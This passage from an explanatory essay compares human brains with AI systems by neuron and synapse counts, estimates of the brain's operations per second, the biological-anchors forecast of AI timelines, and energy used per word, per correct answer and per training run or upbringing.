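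Body size complicates all of these comparisons. Caspar and colleagues calculate that body weight accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in the number of forebrain neurons among mammals, and about 90 per cent among primates. A larger animal may need more neurons to sense and move its body, so a high count need not mean that more neurons are available for thinking. Caspar and colleagues know of only one study that used measured neuron counts and corrected for common ancestry. In that study, birds with more neurons more often invented new ways of feeding in the wild. This is evidence that the number matters, but only for one kind of behaviour in one class of animals.

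### Differences between people

If extra neurons alone made a brain more intelligent, we should also see this effect among members of the same species. Caspar and colleagues report that it holds for guppies bred for different brain sizes, but not for laboratory mice. They call the evidence in humans equivocal because it relies on indirect measures of neuron number and the effect differs between the sexes.

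The number of cortical neurons varies widely between people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies with average counts of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. In each study, the highest individual count was at least about twice the lowest. Nobody has counted neurons in enough people who had previously taken intelligence tests to show what effect such a difference has.

There is much more evidence on brain size, which scanners can measure in living people. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, which means that volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. If you knew only the size of two people's brains, your guess about who would score higher would be slightly better than a coin toss. Even this weak relationship may not come from neuron numbers. *When larger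 brains do not have more neurons* found that, among mice, individuals with larger brains did not have more neurons.

### Why a neuron is not an artificial unit

Neurons also differ from one another. Most neurons in the cerebellum are granule cells, which are tiny and have a handful of inputs, while a large cortical neuron has thousands. *Of mice and men* reports that neurons in one region of human cortex are less than a fifth as densely packed as in the same region in mice, and that the human cells it compared have more branches on their dendrites, the fibres that receive signals. Minke whale neurons have shorter and less branched dendrites than giraffe neurons, so comparing the two animals by neuron count might overstate what the whale's cortex can do.

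An artificial unit's output depends only on the weighted sum of its inputs, but a cortical neuron's output also depends on where and when the signals reach its dendrites. One reason is the NMDA receptor, a channel that opens fully only if it receives a chemical signal while the voltage around it is already raised. Several inputs that arrive close together on one branch can therefore have a much larger effect than the same inputs spread over the cell.

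David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how much this adds in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They took a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal neuron from rat cortex, sent random spikes to its synapses, and recorded its voltage and output spikes. They then trained artificial networks to predict these outputs from the input, to the nearest millisecond. A good match required a network of five to eight layers, with about 1,000 units in total. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the neuron model, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

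The experiment doesn't support multiplying 86 billion neurons by 1,000 units and concluding that a machine would need 86 trillion units to match a brain. Fewer than a fifth of the brain's neurons are in the cortex, and not all of those are large pyramidal cells. The networks also had to imitate a computer model of a neuron, which may be more or less complicated than the living cell, and to predict spikes with a precision that the brain may not always use.

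The number of units needed to imitate a neuron also depends on the kind of unit used. Aaron Spieler and colleagues later designed the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, an artificial neuron with internal memories that fade slowly. It matched the same model cell with fewer than 10,000 parameters, where the deep network had needed millions. Much of the deep network's size therefore came from its unsuitable units rather than the neuron's complexity.

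### Synapses and parameters

Comparing synapses with parameters avoids some of these problems, since learning adjusts both. To compare their storage, we need to know how many bits a synapse holds, which Tom Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 from a microscopic block of rat hippocampus. They looked for pairs of synapses that one axon had formed on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair have received the same signals, so they should be equally strong if learning sets strengths precisely. Their sizes, which correlate with strength, were nearly identical. The differences were so small that the full range of sizes could include at least 26 distinguishable values, or about 4.7 bits per synapse (log₂ 26).

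*More than MACs* multiplies 4.7 bits per synapse by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, which gives 59 to 590 terabytes. This assumes that synapses throughout the human brain are as precise as those in a tiny sample of rat hippocampus, and that their strengths vary independently. If the strengths depend on one another, the brain stores less. But the figure leaves out the information stored in the pattern of connections between neurons. If an axon could have reached any of 10,000 neurons, specifying which one it connects to takes another 13 bits.

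One example of an artificial network is Kimi K2.5, a language model whose parameters the Chinese company Moonshot AI made public in January 2026. It has about 1 trillion parameters. Like many recent models, it sends each token through only a few of its sections, so only about 32 billion parameters are active at a time. The table assumes 8 bits per parameter.

| Parameters counted | Number | Storage | Synapses per parameter | Brain's storage relative to model's |
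|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 trillion | 1 TB | 100–1,000 | 59–590 times |
| Active for one token | 32 billion | 32 GB | 3,100–31,000 | 1,800–18,000 times |

The total parameter count is the better figure for comparing how much the model and the brain can store. Comparing only the active parameters with all the brain's synapses makes the model look much smaller, but most synapses are also idle at any moment. A fairer comparison of activity would count only the synapses passing on spikes, which is a step towards estimating the brain's operations per second. The storage ratio also depends on the number format. Using 4 bits per parameter would halve the model's storage and double the brain's advantage, though the model might work almost as well.

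*More than MACs* instead compares the brain's storage with the memory attached to single AI chips. The largest memory among the 170 chips it surveyed was 288 gigabytes, and the brain stores 200 to 2,000 times as much. But operators already spread large models over many chips, so the memory of one chip doesn't limit the size of a model.

A parameter can also do the work of many synapses. Many image-recognition networks detect edges by applying the same small grid of weights, for example three by three, everywhere in a picture. In a picture of a million pixels, those nine parameters do a job that would otherwise take about nine million separate connections. A brain can't copy a strength from one synapse to another, so it needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field. Language models similarly apply the same parameters at every position in a text, and one stored copy of a model can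 serve many users at once.

Finally, many of the brain's synapses help to run the body, which a language model doesn't have to do. About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. We can't just subtract its synapses, because the cerebellum probably contributes to thinking too, and nobody knows how many synapses a person needs for the tasks that language models perform.

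## How many operations per second does a brain perform?

Any FLOP/s figure for a brain is an estimate of the computing power needed to reproduce some aspect of it, and the figure depends on which aspect. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites estimates that Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in 2008 for different levels of detail. A model that tracks only the activity of whole groups of neurons would need about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and one that tracks the random behaviour of single molecules would need 10⁴³. At a workshop on brain emulation, most participants seemed to expect that the necessary level of detail was somewhere between individual spikes, which would need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and the cell's chemistry, which would need 10²⁵.

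Carlsmith asked the less demanding question of how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, such as reviewing a scientific paper within a week, even if the computer works differently inside. He still based his estimates mainly on the brain's mechanisms, because the brain was the only known system that could do all these tasks. He compared this to planning a brick bridge by studying the only bridge that already crosses the river, which might show that 100,000 bricks are enough without showing the minimum number needed.

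### Synapses times firing rate

The most common method multiplies the number of synapses by the average firing rate, and then by the number of FLOPs needed for each spike that arrives at a synapse. Carlsmith takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. Earlier writers often got higher totals by assuming that neurons fire much faster. In 1998 Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get about 10¹⁷. On Lennie's energy budget, the brain couldn't sustain close to 100 spikes per second in every neuron.

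If a spike only raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, the computer needs one addition each time a spike reaches a synapse. It needs more if it must also model how the effect builds up and fades. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates 40 FLOPs for this, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 to cover other complications. Carlsmith's range for synapses is therefore 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

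This calculation assumes that the computer updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. A simulation that updated every synapse once per millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update.

The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. A brain has far fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to update each neuron hundreds or thousands of times per second, so neurons and synapses can require similar numbers of operations in total. The table shows Carlsmith's figures for several models of a single neuron, scaled up to 10¹¹ neurons.

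| Model of one neuron | FLOPs per millisecond | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial unit that sets negative sums to zero | 0.1 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13 | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model of the ion currents, ignoring the cell's shape | 1,200 | 10¹⁷ |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' deep network | 10⁷ | 10²¹ |
| Detailed model of a branching cortical neuron | 10¹⁰ (very rough) | 10²⁴ |

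The results differ by a factor of 10¹¹, and neuroscientists disagree about which model is detailed enough. Simple models sometimes predict spikes well. One predicted 90.5 per cent of the spiking of a neuron in the visual pathway of a live animal. In another test, a simple model predicted about 60 per cent of the spikes that a cortical neuron in a dish fired when researchers injected a fluctuating current into its cell body. But this method bypasses the dendrites, where much of the complexity may lie. For most circuits, nobody knows what task the neurons perform, so it is unclear which prediction errors would matter.

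Carlsmith thinks that Hodgkin–Huxley models of every neuron would be more than enough. The 10²¹ in the fourth row is probably also too high, because the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron from the previous section matched the same cell with fewer than 10,000 parameters. If each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, modelling the whole brain with these neurons would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

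Other processes might add to the total. Carlsmith guesses that learning needs 1 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event, about the same as signalling, but calls this one of his largest uncertainties. Glia are about as numerous as neurons but use far less energy, so he doubts they would add much. Some neurons also connect through electrical synapses, which pass current directly from cell to cell. These are probably much rarer than chemical synapses, but a simulation might have to update them at every time step.

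### The retina, energy and communication

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on the retina, whose job engineers could already imitate, instead of counting synapses. The retina sends its output to the brain through about a million fibres. Moravec assumed that each fibre signals an edge or a movement about ten times per second, and that a computer vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one. This gives 10⁹ calculations per second for the retina. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so he estimated 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

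The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that simulating 10¹¹ neurons would take 10¹⁵ calculations per second. He scaled up from a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which needed 10⁸ calculations per second.

Such estimates assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its size as the part they start from, and that the program used for comparison does everything that part does. Moravec estimates that the retina needs only 1,000 calculations per second per fibre. Deep networks that predict the spikes of real retinal cells need at least 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell, which would raise his estimate for the whole brain to 10¹⁸ operations per second or more. Carlsmith gives these higher figures little weight, and the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron suggests that such networks may be much larger than necessary.

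Merkle based his 1989 estimate on energy. In many axons, a fatty sheath insulates the fibre, and the spike jumps between gaps in the sheath called nodes of Ranvier. According to Sandberg, Merkle put the energy of one jump at 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. Dividing 10 watts by this gives 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second, which he took to be about the number of synaptic operations per second.

The weak point in Merkle's estimate is the assumption that all 10 watts go into moving spikes along axons. Lennie estimates that spikes account for only 13 per cent of the cortex's energy. If that held for the whole brain, spikes would use 2.6 of its 20 watts, and Merkle's method would give about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Merkle's estimate also can't be used to show how efficient the brain is, because he had to assume the energy per operation to calculate the number of operations.

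The research group AI Impacts instead compared how much signals move around within brains and computers, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of times per second that a signal crosses a connection in a network. It estimated that the brain performs 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The supercomputers it examined had about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. At that ratio, the brain's TEPS would correspond to between 10¹⁶ and a few times 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

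This method isn't independent of the first. AI Impacts gets its range for the brain by multiplying its estimate of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. Using the supercomputers' ratio then means assuming about 600 FLOPs for every synaptic event. That number comes from how engineers divided their budget between processors and the links connecting them, and nothing about the brain supports it.

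Carlsmith points out that a neuron could do a lot of computation even if it receives and sends few bits. Finding the two prime factors of a particular 240-digit number took the equivalent of about 900 years of work by a single processor core, although the number is only about 800 bits long. There is no sign that neurons solve problems of this kind, but we can't rule it out by counting the bits going in and out.

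Physics gives only an upper limit on the brain's computation. At the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, the brain's 20 watts would allow about 10²² bit erasures per second. If the brain does no more than about one FLOP's worth of work per erased bit, 10²² FLOP/s would be enough to match it. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020), Kaplan, a physicist, thought the real requirement was many orders of magnitude lower.

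### Carlsmith's estimate and its limits

After speaking with more than 30 experts, Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that it would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 per cent. He gave most weight to the calculation based on synapses and neurons, and used the other methods mainly to check it.

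His uncertainty seems reasonable given how little neuroscientists can yet simulate. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers published a map of their connections in 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and change everything. The methods revealed patterns in the data but not how the chip processed information.

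Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, also warns that the experts he consulted weren't a representative sample. The way he found them probably favoured people sympathetic to low estimates.

He also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy. In 2020 a $10,000 graphics chip could perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Nvidia rates its H100, released in 2022, at about 10¹⁵ for 16-bit numbers, so one chip now reaches his central estimate. But the H100 has only 80 gigabytes of main memory, so it would take over 700 H100s to hold even 59 terabytes, the lower estimate for the brain's synapses.

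### Operations per joule

An estimate of the brain's operations per second lets us compare how many operations brains and chips perform per joule. *More than MACs*, a 2025 review from Argonne National Laboratory, multiplies 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by a mean firing rate of 0.7 spikes per second, which gives 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second. Dividing by the brain's power use of 20 watts gives 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule.

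The review compares this with the efficiency of 170 AI accelerators, chips designed to run neural networks. Most perform fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit integers approach or exceed that figure. If the trend continues, a digital multiplication could use as little energy as a synaptic operation within about a decade. The data come from a 2023 survey, so they leave out the newest chips.

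The gap is much smaller than the factors of a million or more in the first section, partly because of the choice of machine. The Frontier supercomputer performs about 0.08 trillion operations per joule, so the brain is roughly 40 to 400 times as efficient. But Frontier's rating is for 64-bit arithmetic, which uses far more energy than the 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic that is often enough for a neural network. Synapses seem to store only about 5 bits, so a low-precision chip is the better comparison.

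The result also depends on treating one synaptic event as equivalent to one multiplication, which could be wrong in either direction. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so a single addition may be enough. But a synapse also releases its transmitter at random, responds differently after recent use and takes part in learning. If reproducing all this took 100 FLOPs, the brain would perform the equivalent of 350 to 3,500 trillion FLOPs per joule, and the surveyed chips would be far less efficient.

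Estimates for brains and chips also count energy and operations differently. The brain's figure is its operations per second divided by all 20 watts, including the energy for maintaining cells and for neurons that aren't firing. It counts only the synapses that receive a spike. A chip's rating usually describes its peak speed, when all its arithmetic units are busy, but a chip running a language model often waits for data from memory. Many chips also spend time multiplying by zero, which counts as an operation but adds nothing to the result.

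Even if these problems were solved, we couldn't tell from operations per joule alone which system uses less energy for a task. A chip that performs ten times as many operations per joule as a brain still uses more energy if its method requires a hundred times as many operations.

### Biological anchors

Open Philanthropy commissioned Carlsmith's work partly to help predict when advanced AI would arrive. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used it in a 2020 forecast of transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She needed to know how much computation it would take to train such a system. Nobody knew, so she used several biological quantities as rough guesses, which she called anchors. They included:

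- **The lifetime anchor.** Training takes as much computation as a human brain performs between birth and adulthood.
- **The evolution anchor.** Training takes as much computation as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed. Cotra assumed about 10²⁵ FLOP/s for all the animals alive at one time, most of them tiny worms, over about 10¹⁶ seconds. This gives 10⁴¹ FLOP, although *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the forecast, puts the figure at 10⁴⁵.
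- **The neural network anchors.** A model that runs on about as many FLOP/s as a brain needs as much training as trends in machine learning suggest. The total depends on whether it has to learn from tasks that last seconds or years.

Cotra gave each anchor a weight. She then projected how quickly developers would increase their spending, chips would get cheaper and better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. According to *Biological Anchors*, an earlier essay on the forecast, she estimated a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052.

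Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the amount of computation evolution or a brain uses depends on how evolution or brains work, and that engineers using a different method may need vastly more or less. He noted that nobody would conclude from the brain's 20-watt power consumption that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

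Defenders of the forecast replied that the anchors were mainly meant to bound the estimate. If training on the scale of the evolution anchor would be enough, they argued, a cleverer method could only make AI arrive sooner. Yudkowsky answered that Cotra should then have expected AI well before 2050, because people would keep looking for cleverer methods and probably find some.

I think Yudkowsky is right that we can't use the anchors to work out how much computation a different design needs. Carlsmith makes the same point with his bridge comparison. The anchors would be more informative if the brain's methods were close to the most efficient possible. Paul Christiano, one of Carlsmith's advisers, expected this to be true for at least some tasks, but Carlsmith did not investigate it.

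The forecast's main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra expected better algorithms to improve training efficiency by about 30 per cent a year, relying largely on one study of image recognition. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the real figure was about 200 per cent. Once spending and cheaper chips are included, the computation effectively available for training grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold, or about 140,000-fold over five years instead of 600-fold. With the corrected growth rates, a later version of the model predicts human-level AI in 2030.

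This partly supports each side. Progress has come mostly from the steady growth that Cotra tried to measure, without the radically new approach that Yudkowsky thought might overtake it. But the most important number was the rate at which people would find better algorithms, and nobody could have learned it by measuring a brain.

### A lifetime of computation

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. A person of about 32 has lived for 10⁹ seconds. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain has by then done the equivalent of

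10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP.

GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is among the highest published estimates. Newer models may have used more, but their developers rarely publish the figure. The table compares Grok 4's training with the computation a brain performs in a lifetime, using different estimates of the brain's operations per second.

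| Brain's assumed FLOP/s | FLOP in 10⁹ seconds | Grok 4's training compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times as much |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 1/2,000 as much |

Developers can therefore already use more computation than a brain performs in 32 years, for any estimate within Carlsmith's main range. At the central estimate, training Grok 4 took as much computation as a brain performs in about 16,000 years. This counts against the claim that machines lack the computing power to learn what people learn, unless the brain does far more computation than Carlsmith thinks likely.

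It also shows that a lifetime's worth of computation wasn't enough with the methods of 2025, since Grok 4 used 500 times the anchor and still couldn't do everything a 32-year-old can. The most obvious explanation is that people learn more from each operation, perhaps because evolution has given the newborn brain a useful structure to start from. The brain may also perform more operations than the central estimate.

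Grok 4 and a person learn different things, so the factor of 500 doesn't measure how much more efficiently people learn. Grok 4 trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, on subjects from law to programming, but it didn't have to learn to walk or to recognise a parent's face, as people do. The factor also doesn't measure how much computation a machine needs to learn what a person knows. Better algorithms might reduce that to less than 10²⁴ FLOP, and improvements since 2020 have already reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of performance many times over.

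## How much energy do people and AI systems use for the same work?

People often compare the electricity it takes to train a large AI model with the 20 watts a waking brain uses. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) estimated that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours. Dividing that energy by the brain's power gives only a length of time, about 7,300 years of running a brain. This doesn't show which is more efficient, because developers train a model before anyone uses it, while an adult's brain mostly uses what it has already learned.

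It makes more sense to compare a trained model with an adult doing the same task, or a model's training with a person's upbringing. Trained models and adults often use similar amounts of energy for a task, but training a large model takes far more energy than raising a person.

### Energy per word

At 200 spoken words a minute, a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word, as mentioned in the first section. *More than MACs* compares this with published measurements of 12 language models on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. It counts two tokens per word, so it doubles the models' energy per token. By this measure, the models use much less energy per word than people.

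Those measurements cover only the graphics chips. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, include the rest of the server and the cooling. They multiply a server's power by the time it needs for each token and by the length of the answer, then add the data centre's overhead. For models with more than 200 billion parameters, they estimate a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query. This is close to the 0.24 that Google measured for Gemini and the 0.34 that OpenAI has given for ChatGPT without explaining its method. The median answer in their simulation has 300 tokens, or 150 words, so each word takes about 7 joules, slightly more than a brain uses.

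The energy per word also depends on the model's size. The same method gives about 2 joules per word for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and about 9 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

Many recent models also generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users may see little of it. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a query with about 5,000 tokens of output uses 3.91 watt-hours. If the user sees only 150 words of this output, each of those words takes 94 joules, about 16 times as much as a word of human speech.

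But using speech for the comparison also favours people, who write much more slowly than they talk. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans*, assume that a writer produces 300 words an hour. The table shows how the human figure changes with the activity and with how much of the person's energy use we count.

| Activity | Extra brain activity (1 W) | Whole brain (20 W) | Whole body (100 W) |
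|---|---|---|---|
| Talking, 200 words a minute | 0.3 J per word | 6 J per word | 30 J per word |
| Writing, 300 words an hour | 12 J per word | 240 J per word | 1,200 J per word |

A model that reasons at length before writing 150 words therefore uses less energy per word than a writer's brain, but a model that answers immediately uses more per word than the brain of someone chatting. Neither comparison accounts for quality. A correct 50-word answer may take more energy per word than a rambling 500-word one, even though it is better and takes less energy overall.

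The machine figures also assume busy servers that process many requests together. Oviedo and colleagues found that estimates made without this assumption are 4 to 20 times too high for a large commercial service. These higher estimates might be about right for someone running a model alone on a private server.

### The extra energy of thinking

The 1 watt in the table is the 5 per cent increase during effortful tasks described in the first section. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) supports this figure partly with scans that track a radioactive form of glucose. Brain cells take it up but can't fully break it down, so it collects where they use the most glucose. When someone concentrates on a task, glucose use rises in the regions that the task needs. It falls in the default mode network, a set of regions that are more active at rest, which offsets part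 of the increase.

A task can raise energy use in a single brain region by up to 50 per cent, according to *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap*, a preprint by Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka (2025). For the whole brain, the results they cite range from no significant effect to about 10 per cent. *The Role of Motivation, Glucose and Self-Control in the Antisaccade Task* cites an estimate of 12 per cent. The extra power is therefore probably about 1 watt or less, but it could be as high as 2.4 watts.

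Whole-body measurements also suggest that thinking uses little extra energy. Reading in a chair takes about as much energy as just sitting in it. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka cite a laboratory study in which professional chess players did not use significantly more energy during a match than at rest, contrary to a popular story that players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day during tournaments. If some players lose weight at tournaments, stress is a more likely cause than thinking.

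The brain uses so little extra energy because, even when we rest, it has to maintain the voltages of its neurons, regulate the body and process what we see and hear. The neuroscientist Jordan Theriault told Quanta Magazine that the resting brain probably uses most of its energy to predict what the body will need.

People usually use less energy than AI systems if we count only this extra 1 watt, as an employer should when deciding whether a machine would save energy. An average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, enough to power the extra brain activity for 20 minutes, the whole brain for one minute, or the whole body for 12 seconds.

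For one more query, it would be unfair to count only the extra energy the person uses but all the energy the machine uses, because some of a data centre's machines sit idle and use power whether or not the query arrives. If we count only the chips working on the prompt, Google's measurement falls from 0.24 to 0.10 watt-hours, which is still enough for six minutes of extra brain activity. In the long run, however, the larger figure seems right for the machine, because more demand for answers leads companies to build more servers, including spare ones, but doesn't increase the number of people.

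### Energy per solved problem

Counting correct answers avoids some of the problems with counting words. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks* (Yang and Armour, 2026) reports the energy that 86 publicly available models used on seven tests. One of the tests was the AIME, a mathematics competition for American secondary-school students. The models that scored above 80 per cent used 1.5 to 50 watt-hours per correct answer, depending on the model and the hardware.

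A student has three hours for the 15 problems in the AIME. In that time the brain uses 60 watt-hours and the whole body uses 300. For a student who gets 12 problems right, or 80 per cent, that is 5 watt-hours per correct answer for the brain and 25 for the whole body. These figures can be compared with those for AI systems at about the same level of skill.

| Who solves the problem | Energy per correct answer |
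|---|---|
| Student, extra brain activity | 0.25 Wh |
| Most efficient model, chips only | 1.5 Wh |
| Student, whole brain | 5 Wh |
| Student, whole body | 25 Wh |
| Least efficient model, chips only | 50 Wh |

Going by Google's data, including the rest of the server, idle machines and cooling would roughly double the models' figures, but the order would stay the same. Very few students solve 12 of the problems. A student who solved four in the same three hours would use three times as much energy per correct answer as one who solved 12.

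The best of these models solve hard mathematics problems with less energy than a human brain uses, but with more than the extra energy a student needs to think about them. Energy use also varies widely among the models. On one type of hardware, a Gemma model from Google scored slightly higher on average across the seven tests than a Granite model from IBM, and used about a twenty-seventh of the energy. Either AI or people can therefore appear more efficient, depending on which model is used in the comparison.

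Some of this variation comes from reasoning. Yang and Armour ran 44 configurations with reasoning on and off, using the same model and hardware each time. Reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 percentage points. The score fell in eight cases, partly because some models ran out of tokens before they reached an answer. Later tokens in a long output also take two to five times as much energy as early ones, because the growing text takes up memory that could be used for other requests.

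Energy per token also differs a lot between models. Of two models that generated nearly the same number of tokens, one used 23 times as much energy as the other. This is another reason to distrust per-word comparisons, including those above.

Yang and Armour could not measure closed models such as ChatGPT, and the largest models in their study had about 400 billion parameters. The first section gave an estimate of 150 watt-hours for a programming task delegated to an AI agent. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) notes that a single request may trigger 50 separate calls to a model. Using the estimates by Oviedo and colleagues, 50 short calls would take about 16 watt-hours and 50 long ones about 200, so 150 is plausible for a long task. Whether a programmer would use less energy depends on how long they take, which varies at least as much as the models' energy use.

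### Training and upbringing

A body that uses 100 watts for 20 years consumes 17.5 megawatt-hours, and a 20-watt brain consumes 3.5 megawatt-hours. The body's figure is somewhat too high because children are smaller than adults. The brain's figure may be too low. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka report that the brain takes almost 45 per cent of the body's energy at about the age of five. For a child who eats 1,300 kilocalories a day, that is 28 watts, more than an adult brain uses.

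*More than MACs* estimates that a human body uses 22 megawatt-hours of energy over 25 years, about as much as training a model with 10 billion parameters. Such a model is small by current standards. Meta reports that training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million hours of computing on chips that draw up to 700 watts each. The chips alone would therefore have used up to about 21,600 megawatt-hours.

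We can roughly estimate the energy used to train xAI's Grok 4 from the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the previous section. If each chip achieves 40 per cent of the H100's rated 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and draws 1.1 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the training would take about 350 million chip-hours and use nearly 400,000 megawatt-hours.

| Learner | Energy | Number of 20-year upbringings (whole body) |
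|---|---|---|
| Human brain, 20 years | 3.5 MWh | 0.2 |
| Human body, 20 years | 17.5 MWh | 1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1,287 MWh | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 21,600 MWh | 1,200 |
| Grok 4 (2025), rough estimate | 400,000 MWh | 23,000 |

People use much less energy to learn what they know than AI models do. But a person can do only one job at a time, while a company can run thousands of copies of a trained model. To compare the energy used per task, we have to spread the energy used for learning over all the tasks the learner goes on to do.

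If a model with Grok 4's training energy answers a billion queries a day for a year before its developer replaces it, training adds about 1.1 watt-hours to each query. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that answering queries at that rate takes an average of 0.7 watt-hours each, which brings the total to 1.8 watt-hours per query. Their average is higher than their median because of spare servers and a few very long answers. With Llama 3.1's training energy, training would add only 0.06 watt-hours per query.

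These figures exclude failed runs and smaller experiments, which could add a lot. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* claims that running models now accounts for the vast majority of AI's energy use. This could be true even with training on the scale of Grok 4's, but only if there were more queries, or longer ones, than in this example.

A person who works 1,700 hours a year for 40 years works 68,000 hours. Spreading the 17.5 megawatt-hours used in their upbringing over that time adds about 260 watt-hours to each hour of work. An answer that takes the person one minute then uses 6 watt-hours, of which 4.3 are for the upbringing and 1.7 for running the body during that minute. Counting only the brain, the total is 1.2 watt-hours. The model's 1.8 watt-hours is less than the whole person's energy use but more than the brain's.

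This calculation assigns all the energy a person uses while growing up to their paid work, which is hard to justify. Parents have other reasons for raising children, and adults also use what they learned in childhood to cook, make friends and raise children of their own.

### Does evolution belong in the comparison?

Sam Altman said in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 that it also takes a lot of energy to train a human, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*, which reports criticism from industry leaders and sustainability advocates. Outlook Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Rebuts ChatGPT Energy-Guzzle Claims* quotes him as counting both 20 years of food and the evolution of "the hundred billion people that have ever lived".

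The comparison should arguably include the energy used in evolution, because a baby's brain already has a structure that evolution shaped, while a model starts training with random parameters. If training has to do the work of both evolution and childhood, comparing it with childhood alone makes people look too efficient.

However, engineers design a model's architecture and learning rules before training starts, just as evolution shaped the brain before birth. On this view, evolution corresponds to the research that led to the design, and training is closer to what a person learns in a lifetime than to evolution. The analogy isn't exact, because a genome seems to specify more about how to see, move and want things than a model's code does.

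People don't necessarily compare badly with AI systems, even if we include everyone who has ever lived. If 100 billion people lived for 30 years on average at 100 watts, they used about 2.6 × 10¹² megawatt-hours. Divided among the 8 billion people alive today, this is 330 megawatt-hours each, about a quarter of what it took to train GPT-3. Including our animal ancestors would make the total far larger, and there is no obvious point at which to stop counting them.

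A bigger problem with counting the energy used by human evolution is that language models depend on that evolution too. They learn from text that people wrote, and human engineers designed them. If the energy counts towards a person's answer, it should also count towards a model's. It is better to leave it out of both, especially since nothing we decide now can change how much energy evolution used.

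Comparisons can also include the people who try to learn a skill and fail. To produce one champion at the board game Go, countries train thousands of children who never reach that level, while developers can copy a successful Go program as often as they like. For rare skills like this, producing an expert takes more energy than raising one person. But the other children go on to do other things, so counting the energy of their whole upbringing would overstate the energy needed to produce the champion.

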